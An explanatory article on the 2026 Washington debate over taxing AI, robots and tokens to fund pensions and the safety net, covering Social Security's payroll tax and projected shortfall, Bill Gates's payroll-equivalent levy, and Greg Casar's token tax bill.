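# The Washington debate over taxing AI and robots to pay for pensions and the safety net, 2026

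## How the United States pays for pensions and taxes work and machines

In 2026 several American politicians proposed new taxes on artificial intelligence (AI), on the data centers that run it, or on machines that do work people used to do. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, suggested a tax on robots in 2017. He returned to the idea in August 2026, and in late September he proposed charging such machines the tax that finances American pensions. Representative Greg Casar and Senators Mark Kelly, Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden have their own plans, while the White House and most Republicans in Congress oppose such taxes. On 12 October the Hungarian outlet Index reported that a heated debate had begun in Washington. The story came with claims that leading politicians want these taxes to finance pensions and that the White House wants full deregulation.

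Most American pension money comes from a tax on wages, and a firm that buys a machine pays no such tax on it.

### The payroll tax

Social Security is the US public system of retirement, survivors' and disability pensions. Its trustees, who include the Treasury secretary, report on its finances each year through the Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs it. The latest report is SSA's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), named for the program's formal title, Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance. Social Security paid benefits to 70 million people in December 2025, and about 185 million workers paid into it over the year. Almost all of each year's contributions go straight to people who have already retired, rather than being saved for the contributors' own old age. In recent years contributions have not covered spending. The program took in $1,449 billion in 2025 and spent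 $1,609 billion.

Workers and employers pay into Social Security and Medicare through the payroll tax, which Americans often call FICA after the Federal Insurance Contributions Act. The Social Security part is 12.4 percent of wages, split equally between employee and employer. Another 2.9 percent, split the same way, goes to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Each side therefore pays 7.65 percent. On a salary of $60,000, $4,590 a year comes out of the employee's pay and the employer pays another $4,590. Self-employed people pay both halves.

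In 2026, the Social Security part of the payroll tax applies only to the first $184,500 of a person's earnings. This ceiling moves each year with the national average wage, and *Taxable Social Security wage base in 2027 will be $192,300* (Bell, 2026) gives the next figure. Anyone earning at or above the 2026 ceiling pays $11,439, according to SSA's *Automatic Determinations*, and the employer matches it. A manager earning $500,000 pays as much into Social Security as an engineer earning $184,500, and the manager's and employer's contributions together equal about 4.6 percent of the manager's salary. Medicare's part has no ceiling, and high earners pay an extra 0.9 percent.

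The payroll tax provides 96 percent of Social Security's revenues, according to *Social Security's Finances* (Dahl, 2026), testimony to the Senate Budget Committee from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress. The Trustees' summary, *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (SSA, 2026), gives 91 percent for the retirement and survivors' part alone. The figures differ mostly because the Trustees include interest on past savings and Dahl does not. Apart from interest, the small remainder of revenue comes from income tax that better-off pensioners pay on their benefits.

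### The trust funds and the shortfall

Payroll tax receipts go into trust funds, federal accounts whose money the law reserves for one purpose. Social Security has two, a large one for retirees and survivors and a much smaller one for disabled workers. When a fund takes in more than it spends, the Treasury borrows the surplus and gives the fund interest-bearing government securities in return. The retirement fund built up these securities in earlier decades and has been cashing them in since 2021. It held $2,338 billion at the end of 2025, $200 billion less than a year earlier.

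Social Security's reserves are shrinking at an increasing rate and are projected to run out in 2032. The Trustees expect this in the fourth quarter. The Congressional Budget Office's newest projections, from September 2026, put it around the middle of the year, according to *CBO Projects Social Security Nearing Insolvency* (2026) from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a Washington group that presses for smaller deficits. Payroll taxes would keep coming in after that, so pensions would shrink rather than stop.

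| | Trustees | CBO |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement fund runs out | late 2032 | mid-2032 |
| Share of retirement benefits payable at that point | 78% | 74% |
| Share payable in 2100 | 62% | 60% |
| Date if Congress merged the retirement and disability funds | 2034 | 2033 |
| 75-year gap, share of taxable payroll | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| 75-year gap, share of GDP | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Any new tax has to be compared with the 75-year gap, which the Trustees put at 4.42 percent of taxable payroll. Taxable payroll is the sum of all earnings on which people owe Social Security tax, so it excludes earnings above the ceiling. Congress could roughly close the gap by immediately raising the 12.4 percent rate to about 16.8 percent and leaving it there until 2100. Payroll tax receipts in 2025 imply a taxable payroll of about $10.7 trillion, and 4.42 percent of that is around $470 billion a year. Even with this increase,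 the funds would be nearly empty again at the end of the 75 years, with costs still above income.

The measure is also sensitive to factors unrelated to pensions. CBO's version of the gap fell from 4.71 to 4.55 percent of payroll between its 2025 and 2026 projections. In *How a smaller Social Security deficit can lead to a larger federal debt*, Biggs (2026) traces most of the improvement to a higher assumed interest rate on federal debt, 4.3 percent instead of 3.6. Forecasters discount future deficits to today's value, so a higher rate makes a deficit in 2080 look smaller without changing its dollar amount. This sort of adjustment affects the 2032 date much less.

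The Trustees' gap went the other way, rising from 3.82 percent in their 2025 report to 4.42 percent. Most of the increase came because they now expect fewer births and less immigration, and so fewer future workers for each pensioner. About 0.16 points came from changes in law, chiefly the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025. The act reduced the income tax that pensioners pay on their benefits, which goes to the trust funds. The Trustees do not list automation among the causes. The pension shortfall that the 2026 proposals might help to fill comes from an aging population.

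### What happens when the fund is empty

Under current law, Social Security cannot borrow, and it can spend only its yearly income plus whatever remains in its trust fund. The disability fund is financially sound, but the retirement fund cannot draw on it unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

The law does not specify how the agency should share out the cut, Dahl told the senators. To illustrate the effect, CBO assumed the same percentage cut for every recipient, old and new. It estimated at the time that benefits would be 7 percent lower in 2032 and an average of 28 percent lower over the following four years, a total loss of $2.7 trillion. The September projections later lowered the percentage slightly. Other methods, such as sparing people with the smallest pensions, would spread the same total loss differently.

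Budget rules require CBO to assume in its main projections that pensioners will keep receiving full benefits after the fund runs dry, although CBO (2026) acknowledges that there would be no legal authority for the payments. In effect, the projections already include a transfer from general tax revenue that Congress has not approved. If a new tax funded Social Security, those projections would therefore show a smaller federal deficit, but under the law the money would keep pension checks at their full size.

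Few people in Washington expect Congress to let the cut happen. Preventing it would require money, and general revenue is a real possibility because it already supports part of Medicare. The Medicare fund that pays for doctors' visits and prescription drugs got about three quarters of its 2025 income from the Treasury and most of the rest from patients' premiums. Both adjust every year to expected costs, so the fund never runs out, but it puts a growing burden on the rest of the budget.

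### How the tax system treats a machine

A firm that hires a worker pays the employer's half of the payroll tax on top of the wage, but it pays no such tax when it buys a robot, a server or a software license, because there is no wage. The people who designed and built the machine did pay payroll tax on their earnings, so some of that tax is included in its price, but the machine's later work generates no further payroll tax.

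Income tax, by contrast, falls on profit, so a firm can subtract its costs from its revenue before working out what it owes. Firms have always deducted wages and the employer's share of payroll tax in full in the year they pay them. They do the same with running costs, such as a monthly subscription to an AI service. Firms traditionally depreciate equipment that lasts for years, which means they deduct its price in installments over a period that depends on the type of asset.

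Expensing, which tax lawyers also call 100 percent bonus depreciation, lets a firm deduct the whole price of a machine in the first year. Congress allowed this temporarily in 2017. The permitted share began to fall in 2023, stood at 40 percent for 2025 and was due to reach zero for most property in 2027, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Provides Guidance on Post-OBBB Bonus Depreciation*. The 2025 tax act permanently restored the full deduction for qualifying property acquired after 19 January 2025. It also added a similar allowance for certain new buildings, according to EY (2025).

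The value of expensing to a firm is easy to overstate, because it changes only the timing of the deduction. At a corporate tax rate of 21 percent, deducting the price of a $100,000 machine saves $21,000 in tax. With expensing, the firm saves all of it in the first year; under a simple five-year schedule, it would save $4,200 a year. At 5 percent interest, having the money early is worth about $1,900. The employer's half of the payroll tax on $100,000 of wages is $7,650, or about $6,000 after the firm deducts that as well. In this example, avoiding the payroll tax is worth about three times as much as the faster write-off, though expensing matters more for equipment with a longer schedule or when interest rates are high. These two advantages are the core of Gates's argument that the tax system favors machines over people.

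Expensing lets businesses deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they pay for it, as they already could with wages. Its defenders see this as removing a penalty on investment. That view is fair for the income tax, but expensing leaves the payroll tax on wages unchanged.

### When income moves from wages to profits

Pension funding depends on wages below the ceiling, which amount to only about a third of GDP, so it can shrink while the economy grows. For example, if an economy produces 100, of which 35 is wages subject to Social Security tax, the 12.4 percent tax brings in 4.34. If machines then raise output to 110 but take over enough work that taxable wages fall to 33, the tax brings in 4.09, about 6 percent less, from an economy that is 10 percent larger. The gain goes to profits, and any tax the firms' owners pay on those goes to the Treasury's general account, not the trust funds.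 Meanwhile, the pensions owed hardly change for years because they depend on past earnings. A milder version of this is already happening without AI. Dahl expects payroll tax receipts to slip relative to GDP over the next three decades because pay is growing fastest among the highest earners, and much of their pay is above the ceiling. The Center for Retirement Research's *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (2026) points to another cause, the rising share of compensation that employers provide as health benefits, which are not subject to payroll tax. AI could widen either the gap between high and low earners or the gap between wages and profits, but how much revenue would be lost is far less settled.

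Higher productivity helps Social Security as long as it raises workers' pay. In their 2026 report, the Trustees assumed somewhat faster productivity growth up to 2035 and noticeably faster growth in real earnings. Their economic revisions together narrowed the 75-year gap by 0.10 percentage points of payroll.

### Robot taxes, token taxes and excises

If wages are a shrinking tax base, the obvious response is to tax something else, and the 2026 proposals differ mainly in what they would tax. A robot tax is any tax on machines or software because they do work that people did or could do. It could apply to a factory arm or a program that answers customers' emails, and the hard part is deciding which machines and programs count. A token tax avoids that question by taxing the use of AI models for any purpose. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model takes in and produces.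 AI companies usually price their services by the token, so a government could charge either a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the revenue from token sales.

A token tax is an excise, a tax on a particular good, service or activity, like the taxes on gasoline and cigarettes. The seller owes an excise whether or not it makes a profit, so AI companies that are still losing money would owe a token tax even if they owed no income tax.

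None of these taxes would automatically pay for pensions. New federal revenue goes to the general fund unless Congress assigns it by law to a trust fund, as it did with the income tax on pensioners' benefits.

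## Bill Gates's plan to charge machines a payroll tax

Gates first proposed the tax in an interview with Delaney (2017), the editor of the business news site Quartz. He compared a robot with a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work. The government collects income tax and Social Security tax on that worker's pay, and if a robot takes over the job, Gates said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level." Morris (2017) summarized this for Fortune as a charge equal to the worker's income tax, paid by the robot's owner or maker, but the full quotation in Windows Central's *Bill Gates says robots that take your job should pay taxes too* also includes Social Security tax. So the idea included pension contributions from the start, though only as one of several taxes lost when a robot replaces a worker.

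Gates had other uses in mind for the money: paying people to look after the elderly and to work with children in schools. He thought governments should oversee this rather than businesses. Former drivers, cashiers and factory workers would retrain for these jobs. He also wanted the tax to slow automation somewhat, because he expected machines to become good enough at many activities at about the same time.

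The European Parliament voted down a similar idea that month, and economists objected that Gates's tax would hurt growth. Pringle (2026) recalls in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* that former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called the tax "protectionism against progress." Robert Seamans of New York University argued that firms would buy fewer robots, which would reduce hiring and slow wage growth where robots help workers rather than replace them.

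### The August essay

Gates returned to the subject in late August 2026 with an essay of nearly 6,000 words, *The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical*. He expected AI to eliminate many jobs permanently, first in offices and later in trades such as construction as robots improve. In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint, he asks for a tax on both AI tokens and robots. He argues that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually deduct the price of a robot immediately, so "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines."

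Gates expects the tax to slow automation "a little" and to help pay for a stronger safety net and for retraining. He wants it targeted so that it does not hold back uses such as cheaper medicine and education. He concedes to the economists that the tax is not optimally efficient, but he thinks they overlook what work is worth to people and to society. He thinks a country growing richer through AI could afford some inefficiency to keep people employed.

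Gates also gave a budgetary reason for the tax. Pringle reports that Gates expects income tax revenue to fall if fewer people work, just as more people need help. He wants the aid to go to people who lose their jobs to machines, people who end up with shorter hours or lower pay, and the places with the heaviest losses. He does not list retirees among the recipients.

The essay pairs the tax with "Human Reserved" work, jobs that society would keep for people even where machines could do them. Some would be reserved permanently, and others for long enough to protect workers who cannot realistically change careers. Gates told Axios that even a very extreme version of Human Reserved work could cover at most 40 percent of jobs at first (*Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, 2026). In the same interview, he called his tax idea "a change to the tax system that's greater than any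 in my lifetime" and said politics was also more polarized than at any time in his life.

### A payroll tax for machines

Gates gave more detail on 29 September in an interview with the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein. He proposed that the government define a "unit of labor" and that companies pay "the same FICA tax that a human worker would pay" for it, whether a person or a machine did the work, according to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026). TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026) reports that Gates thinks companies could pay the tax from what they save by not employing people. He also said society need not use AI for a job just because it is cheaper.

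This payroll-equivalent levy would charge automated work the payroll tax that a human would have incurred for it. It is narrower than the 2017 proposal because it leaves out income tax, and it is the version most closely tied to pensions. A job paying $50,000 would raise the same amount, through either payroll tax or the levy, whether the firm kept the worker or bought the machine. Congress would still have to assign the levy's revenue to the trust funds.

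Two weeks later, on Sunday 11 October, Gates said that society would soon have to decide how to tax AI and which jobs to reserve for people, according to The Sentinel's *Bill Gates Urges Society to Decide on AI Taxation* (2026).

### The pension claim in Index

The Hungarian report appeared the next evening. Siklós (2026), *Adóztassák meg a robotokat! Harc indult az MI okozta tömeges elbocsátások ellen* ("Tax the robots! A fight has begun against mass layoffs caused by AI"), opens by describing a heated debate in Washington while AI rapidly transforms the world economy. In Index's summary under the headline, Bill Gates argues that a robot tax is necessary because pension systems could otherwise collapse.

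That sentence is the newspaper's wording. In the remarks above, Gates talks about retraining, care work and the safety net, and proposes charging machines the tax that pays for Social Security, but he does not predict that pension systems will collapse. An editor could easily have inferred a collapse from his remarks, because pensions lose funding if machines replace the workers whose wages pay for them. For the United States, though, "collapse" overstates the projected cut of about a quarter in benefits, which is due to aging rather than automation.

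### What the December letter asks for

On 4 December Gates published an open letter to the members of the incoming Congress, with seven steps for their first 100 days. The fourth, on jobs, includes better tracking of the job market, retraining that starts now, and tax rules that favor employment (Stan, 2026, *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*). Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, reports that Gates urged lawmakers to "consider" changing tax law to encourage employment rather than automation. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, reports the same request and a suggestion to reserve some jobs, including teaching, for people.

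None of the three accounts mentions a tax on robots or tokens, or a payroll tax for machines. The request they describe is broad enough to include one, but it would equally cover a subsidy for hiring, a slower write-off for equipment or a lower payroll tax on wages. The accounts therefore leave it unclear whether Gates still wants Congress to adopt the plan he described to Klein, or has settled for any measure with the same goal that can pass. A levy on machines and a payroll tax cut would both make workers cheaper relative to machines, but the levy could bring money into Social Security, while the cut would take money out unless Congress replaced it from general revenue.

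### Does the tax system favor machines?

Gates contrasts a tax firms pay on workers with a deduction they take for machines, but firms deduct wages just as quickly. The table uses the 21 percent federal tax rate on profits to compare a worker who earns $50,000 with a $50,000 machine that qualifies for expensing.

| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wage or purchase price | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Employer's half of the payroll tax | $3,825 | $0 |
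| Employee's half, taken from the wage | $3,825 | $0 |
| Profit tax saved by deducting the wage or price | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| Profit tax saved by deducting the employer's half | $803 | $0 |
| Final cost to the firm | $42,522 | $39,500 |

The deduction is worth the same $10,500 in both columns, so it gives the machine no advantage over the worker. The difference comes from the payroll tax, which is $7,650 on the worker and nothing on the machine. The firm directly pays only the employer's half, which makes the worker about $3,000 more expensive. But a worker who owed no payroll tax could accept a lower wage and take home the same amount. If the firm could save both halves, the gap would be about $6,000.

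Expensing keeps the profit tax from discouraging the purchase of a machine, which is a different effect from the one Gates describes. Suppose the $50,000 machine brings in $55,000 a year later and is then worn out, a return of 10 percent. Deducting the price reduces the firm's cost to $39,500, and tax on the income reduces what it receives to $43,450, which is still 10 percent more than it spent. The return is unchanged because the government has covered 21 percent of the cost and taken 21 percent of the proceeds. For the same reason, the profit tax doesn't discourage hiring either. The payroll tax does add to the cost of hiring, and it doesn't apply to machines. Gates is right that the federal tax system favors machines, but the write-off is not the cause, so it is the wrong provision to change if Congress wants to correct that.

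The remaining advantage can also be smaller than $7,650. If half the price of a machine pays for American wages at its manufacturer and suppliers, those wages have already generated about $3,800 in payroll tax. Charging the machine's work the full human rate would then tax some of that labor twice. An imported robot has generated no American payroll tax, and Gates notes that much of the advanced work on dexterous robots is happening abroad, mainly in China.

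The levy could save jobs where automation barely saves money, but it would mostly raise revenue where machines are far cheaper than people. In his essay, Gates imagines a worker on $20 an hour losing a job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. With the employer's half of the payroll tax, the worker costs $21.53. A levy equal to the full tax on a $20 wage would add $3.06 to the robot's cost, bringing it to $13.06. The robot would still be almost 40 percent cheaper, so the firm would buy it and pay the levy. The levy would make the worker the cheaper choice only if the robot cost more than $18.47 an hour. Gates likewise expects the tax to slow automation only "a little."

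### Defining a unit of labor

The payroll tax is easy to collect because every employee has a wage, which the employer records and reports. A machine has a price instead, which may have little to do with the value of the human work it does. For a job that pays $50,000 a year, the next table compares five years of payroll tax under two possible rules. In this example, the robot costs $50,000 and lasts five years, and the AI service costs $5,000 a year.

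| Who or what does the job | Tax at 15.3% of the wage or price | Tax at 15.3% of the human wage |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | $38,250 | $38,250 |
| Robot | $7,650 | $38,250 |
| AI service | $3,825 | $38,250 |

Gates's phrase about the tax "a human worker would pay" suggests the second rule. That rule would fully replace the lost contributions, but the tax on the AI service would be one and a half times the service's price, and the rate would rise further as AI became cheaper. Taxing the price is much simpler, but about 90 percent of the contributions would be lost when the AI service took over the job, which defeats the purpose of a payroll-equivalent tax.

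Using the human wage requires someone to decide what that wage would have been. This is feasible in the first year, when the firm still has the dismissed worker's payslips. Ten years later there may be no one left in the occupation, and the tax authority would have to guess how to adjust an old official wage. The authority would also have to decide how many workers the machine counts as, because the Social Security part of the tax stops at $184,500 of earnings per person. The Social Security tax on software that does $1 million worth of work a year would be $124,000 if it did the work of twenty people earning $50,000 each, but about $45,800 if it did the work of two lawyers earning $500,000 each.

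Most office software does only part of a job, which makes the counting even harder. If a company with 100 employees earning $50,000 each buys a program that can do a tenth of everyone's work, the program supplies ten workers' worth of labor by Gates's definition, and the company would owe $76,500 a year. If the company cuts its staff to 90, the levy exactly replaces the payroll tax those ten people generated. If it keeps all 100 and they get more done, no payroll tax is lost, and the company is taxed for giving its employees a better tool. The law could limit the levy to actual job losses, but a company could then avoid it by not replacing people who leave or by blaming the cuts on weak sales.

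A new firm poses the opposite problem. Suppose five founders use AI to run an insurance agency that would once have needed fifty employees. A tax on replacing workers would not apply to them, because they have never dismissed anyone, but it would apply to an older competitor that automated the same tasks. Over time the untaxed newcomers would take business from the taxed incumbents, and the jobs would disappear anyway. The version Gates described to Klein avoids this because it is based on the labor supplied, whether or not anyone was dismissed. But it would require the tax authority to estimate the payroll of a hypothetical fifty-person agency, and the founders would have an incentive to argue that a well-run agency needed only twenty people.

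The tax could also fall on work that no one did before. A program might read ten million pages of old medical records to look for missed diagnoses. A person who read 200 pages a day for 250 days a year would need 200 years, so at $50,000 a year the equivalent human labor would come to $10 million in wages and about $1.5 million in payroll tax. No hospital would have hired 200 people for this, so Social Security has lost nothing, but the tax would stop many hospitals from running the program. Gates would presumably exempt it as one of the beneficial uses he wants to protect. The exemption would also need a definition, and every software company with a health care customer would try to qualify.

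The phrase "unit of labor" also fails to exclude older technology, such as spreadsheets, dishwashers and cash machines, that does work people once did. Congress could tax only machines bought after a certain date, or only those that use AI. Either rule would be workable, but firms could then owe different amounts on two machines that do identical work, depending on each machine's age or design.

### Tokens as a substitute

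A tax on tokens, which Gates also proposed in August, would avoid most of these estimates, since AI companies already count tokens for billing. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argues in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* that tokens are the wrong thing to count, and compares taxing them to taxing keystrokes. A high school class that works through calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a model that replaces a customer service center of 40 people might use relatively few. The tax could fall most heavily on education, which Gates wants to spare.

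Etzioni also points to falling prices. Performance at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and seven cents by October 2024. He concludes that the safety net would depend on a number that shrinks every year while job losses grow. This is a serious problem for a tax on revenue from token sales only if use grows more slowly than prices fall. A fixed charge per token would not shrink, but it would become a larger part of the price as prices fell, making AI that runs on a customer's own laptop, or on servers in a country without the tax, steadily more attractive. The calculus class is the more damaging example, because no tax rate can fix the problem it shows. Token counts measure how much a model processes, but a tax meant to replace lost wages has to depend on whose work the model is doing.

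Despite this, Etzioni supports a robot tax, and he repeats Gates's comparison of payroll tax with the immediate write-off. He would prefer to equalize the tax treatment of labor and capital and spend the proceeds on retraining and on topping up the pay of workers who move to worse-paid jobs. Congress could attempt to equalize the treatment through tax rates and deductions, without defining a unit of labor. Like Gates in August, Etzioni would give the money to displaced workers, and his proposal does not include pensions.

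### Jensen Huang's objection

All of this assumes that AI will reduce the total amount of paid human work. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects it to create more jobs overall, on a scale never seen before, though he accepts that it will disrupt many jobs and that those workers will need support. *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (Pringle, 2026) reports the reply he gave on Fox Business in the week of Gates's essay. Huang does not object to taxes in general and is comfortable with proposals to tax the very rich more. But he argues that when companies become more productive, "they don't lay off people, they hire more people," because most companies want to grow and higher profits let them invest in growing.

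A tax on AI would make the chips Huang sells less profitable to use, but his argument has historical precedent. Mechanization has eliminated most farm work and much factory work without leaving most people permanently unemployed. If AI follows the same pattern, payroll tax receipts will grow with employment, and a tax on machines will mainly slow the technology that creates the new jobs.

Gates answers that the pattern held because new jobs needed human thinking, which machines could not supply, and because Americans had several generations to move from agriculture to offices. AI can supply that thinking, and companies can adopt it quickly, so Gates calls the comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading" in *My open letter to Congress about AI*. This weakens Huang's appeal to history, but it does not establish that total employment will fall. People may still want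 other people to do work that machines can do, and Gates himself expects cheaper software to create new demand for some engineers.

Huang also generalizes from individual companies to the whole economy, which can be misleading because a company's payroll doesn't show jobs lost at its competitors. A company that automates and doubles its sales may well hire more people while its competitors lose customers and lay off even more.

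Labor market figures from the summer of 2026 give each of them some support. The updated Stanford study that Etzioni cites found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work, up from 15 percent a year earlier. The same researchers saw no widespread displacement across the economy, and unemployment was 4.1 percent in July. Etzioni interprets the damage as jobs that companies never advertise, which would explain why young people feel it first. A levy triggered by dismissals would miss these losses.

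Pension funding depends on pay as well as the number of jobs. If employment rose by 2 percent while average taxable pay fell by 5 percent, Huang would be right about jobs, but Social Security would still collect about 3 percent less.

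## Greg Casar's tax on AI tokens

The House of Representatives already had a bill to tax AI tokens when Gates called for such a tax in late August. Its sponsor, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 6 August with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). Ro Khanna of California joined them two weeks later, and Fortune covered the bill on 1 September (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The House sent it to the Education and Workforce Committee and to Ways and Means, which writes tax law, and has not voted on it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so Casar would have to introduce it again.

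### What the bill taxes

The tax would be an annual excise on companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill's terms, puts it at 2 percent of the market value of the tokens a company's models process or 3 percent of what the company charges for AI services, including in dealings with affiliated firms, whichever is larger. Some research and nonprofit uses are exempt. The tax would take effect one year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend or adjust it in an extraordinary national emergency.

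In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said the double measure is meant to stop companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token."

Casar's "token tax" is mostly a 3 percent tax on AI sales, with a second measure, 2 percent of the tokens' market value, to cover AI that companies give away or underprice. A company that sells $100 million worth of tokens at market price would owe $3 million under the sales measure and $2 million under the token measure, so it would pay $3 million. The token measure produces the larger bill only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company charges, which could happen with a free chatbot. If a company's models process tokens worth $100 million but it earns only $40 million, because most people use the free version, it would owe $2 million instead of $1.2 million.

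How much the second measure would cover depends on which tokens count. PolicyRisk refers to tokens processed, which would include free use. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, refers to the tokens companies "sell," which would leave most free use untaxed.

Casar proposed a different check in the spring, in an article for the American Prospect. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) called for measuring both tokens and the computing power used to train and run the models, with a higher rate for large corporations than for individuals. Sales revenue is easier to audit than computing power because companies already report it for other taxes.

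### The unemployment trigger and the jobs program

The rates of 2 and 3 percent apply while U-4 unemployment is at or below 5 percent. U-4 is an official measure that counts the unemployed plus people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. It is usually a few tenths of a point above the headline rate, which was 4.1 percent in July, so the starting rates would have applied this summer. Above 5 percent, both rates rise with unemployment.

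Casar argues that the tax ties the solution to the problem, because revenue would grow as AI put people out of work. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says in the statement from Casar's office that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of workers. But the tax is on AI sales, which could boom without mass unemployment if AI mainly makes workers more productive, as Jensen Huang expects. The tax would then raise a lot of money for a program with few displaced workers to help.

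The trigger can also be met for reasons unrelated to AI. Headline unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 after a banking crisis, and under a law like this one AI companies would have paid more as a result. The extra money would still be useful, since a public jobs program helps in any recession, but the companies would be paying for damage they had not caused.

All the revenue would go into a new trust fund for a Work Protection Administration, which the bill would create in the Department of Labor. The name recalls the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Depression. States, cities, tribes, schools, unions and nonprofit organizations would compete for grants to create jobs in 17 fields, including housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The new agency would not hire people itself. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week,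 health coverage comparable to what federal employees get, and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund's money each year could pay for training.

None of the tax would go directly to Social Security, but a little would get there through the payroll tax on the new jobs. A job paying $40,000 would bring Social Security $4,960. If that job cost the jobs program $60,000 with benefits included, about 8 cents of each dollar spent would go to Social Security. This would be a gain only if the worker would otherwise have been out of work.

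Casar deliberately chose jobs over cash payments. He told the Times he finds the idea of a small universal basic income "dystopic," and he compares offering only retraining during mass unemployment to giving swimming lessons on the Titanic.

### What a million tokens would cost

Before an AI model processes text, a program splits it into tokens from a fixed list. A common English word is usually one token and a rare one may be several, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Companies set prices per million tokens and generally charge more for output than for input. Models that reason at length before answering produce many extra tokens, which the customer pays for but may never see.

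If a company charges $10 per million tokens, Casar's tax on a million tokens would be 30 cents. The investor Mark Cuban has floated a fixed charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens instead, according to the blogger ranbeer. A 50-cent charge would be 5 percent of the $10 price. The next table shows both taxes on a task, such as reviewing a contract, that takes 100,000 tokens at first.

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens used | Cost of the task before tax | 3% of the price | 50 cents per million tokens |
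|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | 100,000 | $1.00 | 3 cents | 5 cents |
| Price falls by 90% | $1 | 100,000 | 10 cents | 0.3 cents | 5 cents |
| Model uses five times as many tokens | $10 | 500,000 | $5.00 | 15 cents | 25 cents |
| Five times the tokens at a fifth of the price | $2 | 500,000 | $1.00 | 3 cents | 25 cents |

When the price falls by 90 percent, the fixed charge rises from 5 to 50 percent of the cost, while Casar's tax stays at 3 percent and raises a tenth as much. The last row plausibly describes a newer model that uses more tokens to reason, at a lower price per token. The customer still pays a dollar for the same contract, but the fixed charge is five times as high.

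A token is such a small unit that politicians can misjudge the size of a per-token tax. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, proposed a token tax in May while running in the Democratic primary for the US Senate. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) describes it as a modest fee of "a fraction of a cent per token." Even a tenth of a cent per token is $1,000 per million tokens, a hundred times the price in the example. A fee equal to Casar's 30 cents per million tokens would be 0.00003 cents per token.

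McMorrow's plan also has a fund for apprenticeships and retraining. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* says companies that automate jobs would pay for the fund, while the token tax would support food aid and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. NOTUS's *AI Is Scaring American Workers. Mallory McMorrow Sees An Opportunity* says a tax on large corporations' use of AI would pay for the fund. Neither account includes pensions.

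### Taxing the count or taxing the price

A fixed charge per token also depends on a unit that the taxed company defines. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel point out in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (2026) that the same prompt can produce different token counts in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and that each company can change its method. The economist David Friedman, whose objections The AI Daily Brief summarizes, notes that Mandarin text takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages take ten to fifteen times as many. A company could halve its tax by using larger tokens without changing anything its customers receive.

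A tax on the price avoids this. If a company doubles the size of its tokens and charges twice as much for each, its revenue and its tax stay the same. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists an AI revenue tax and a token tax as separate options, and Casar's bill is mostly a revenue tax.

Taxing revenue also has a weakness, because companies often sell AI as part of something else. Suppose an office software package costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant. The seller could attribute $20 of that to AI and owe 60 cents, or attribute $2 and owe 6 cents. Casar's token measure would set a minimum. If the assistant typically processes $10 worth of tokens a month, the seller would owe at least 2 percent of that, or 20 cents. The tax authority would still need a market value for the tokens, which is easy to find when the company sells the same model separately and much harder when it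 doesn't.

Economists object more generally that taxing something businesses use in production is less efficient than taxing their profits, and the Times put this objection to Casar. The tax may lead a firm to give up a use of AI that was worth slightly more than its pre-tax cost. A software company could also pay the tax twice, on the AI it buys and again on the product it builds and sells. The AI Daily Brief reports that a Brookings Institution paper favors taxing consumers' purchases of AI and exempting sales between businesses.

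Casar replied that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. He had argued in the spring that his tax would work even if employers laid people off before AI companies made a profit. That is a good reason to expect revenue sooner, but it doesn't answer the efficiency objection. Exempting business purchases would answer it, but would also remove most of what Casar wants to tax, since it is employers who replace workers with AI.

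### Amodei's 3 percent

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had already suggested that perhaps 3 percent of the money a company makes each time someone uses its model could go to the government for redistribution. He called this reasonable, although it was "not in my economic interest." According to the article, such a tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as fast as Amodei expects. To raise $1 trillion a year at 3 percent, AI companies would need about $33 trillion in annual sales, roughly the yearly output of the US economy.

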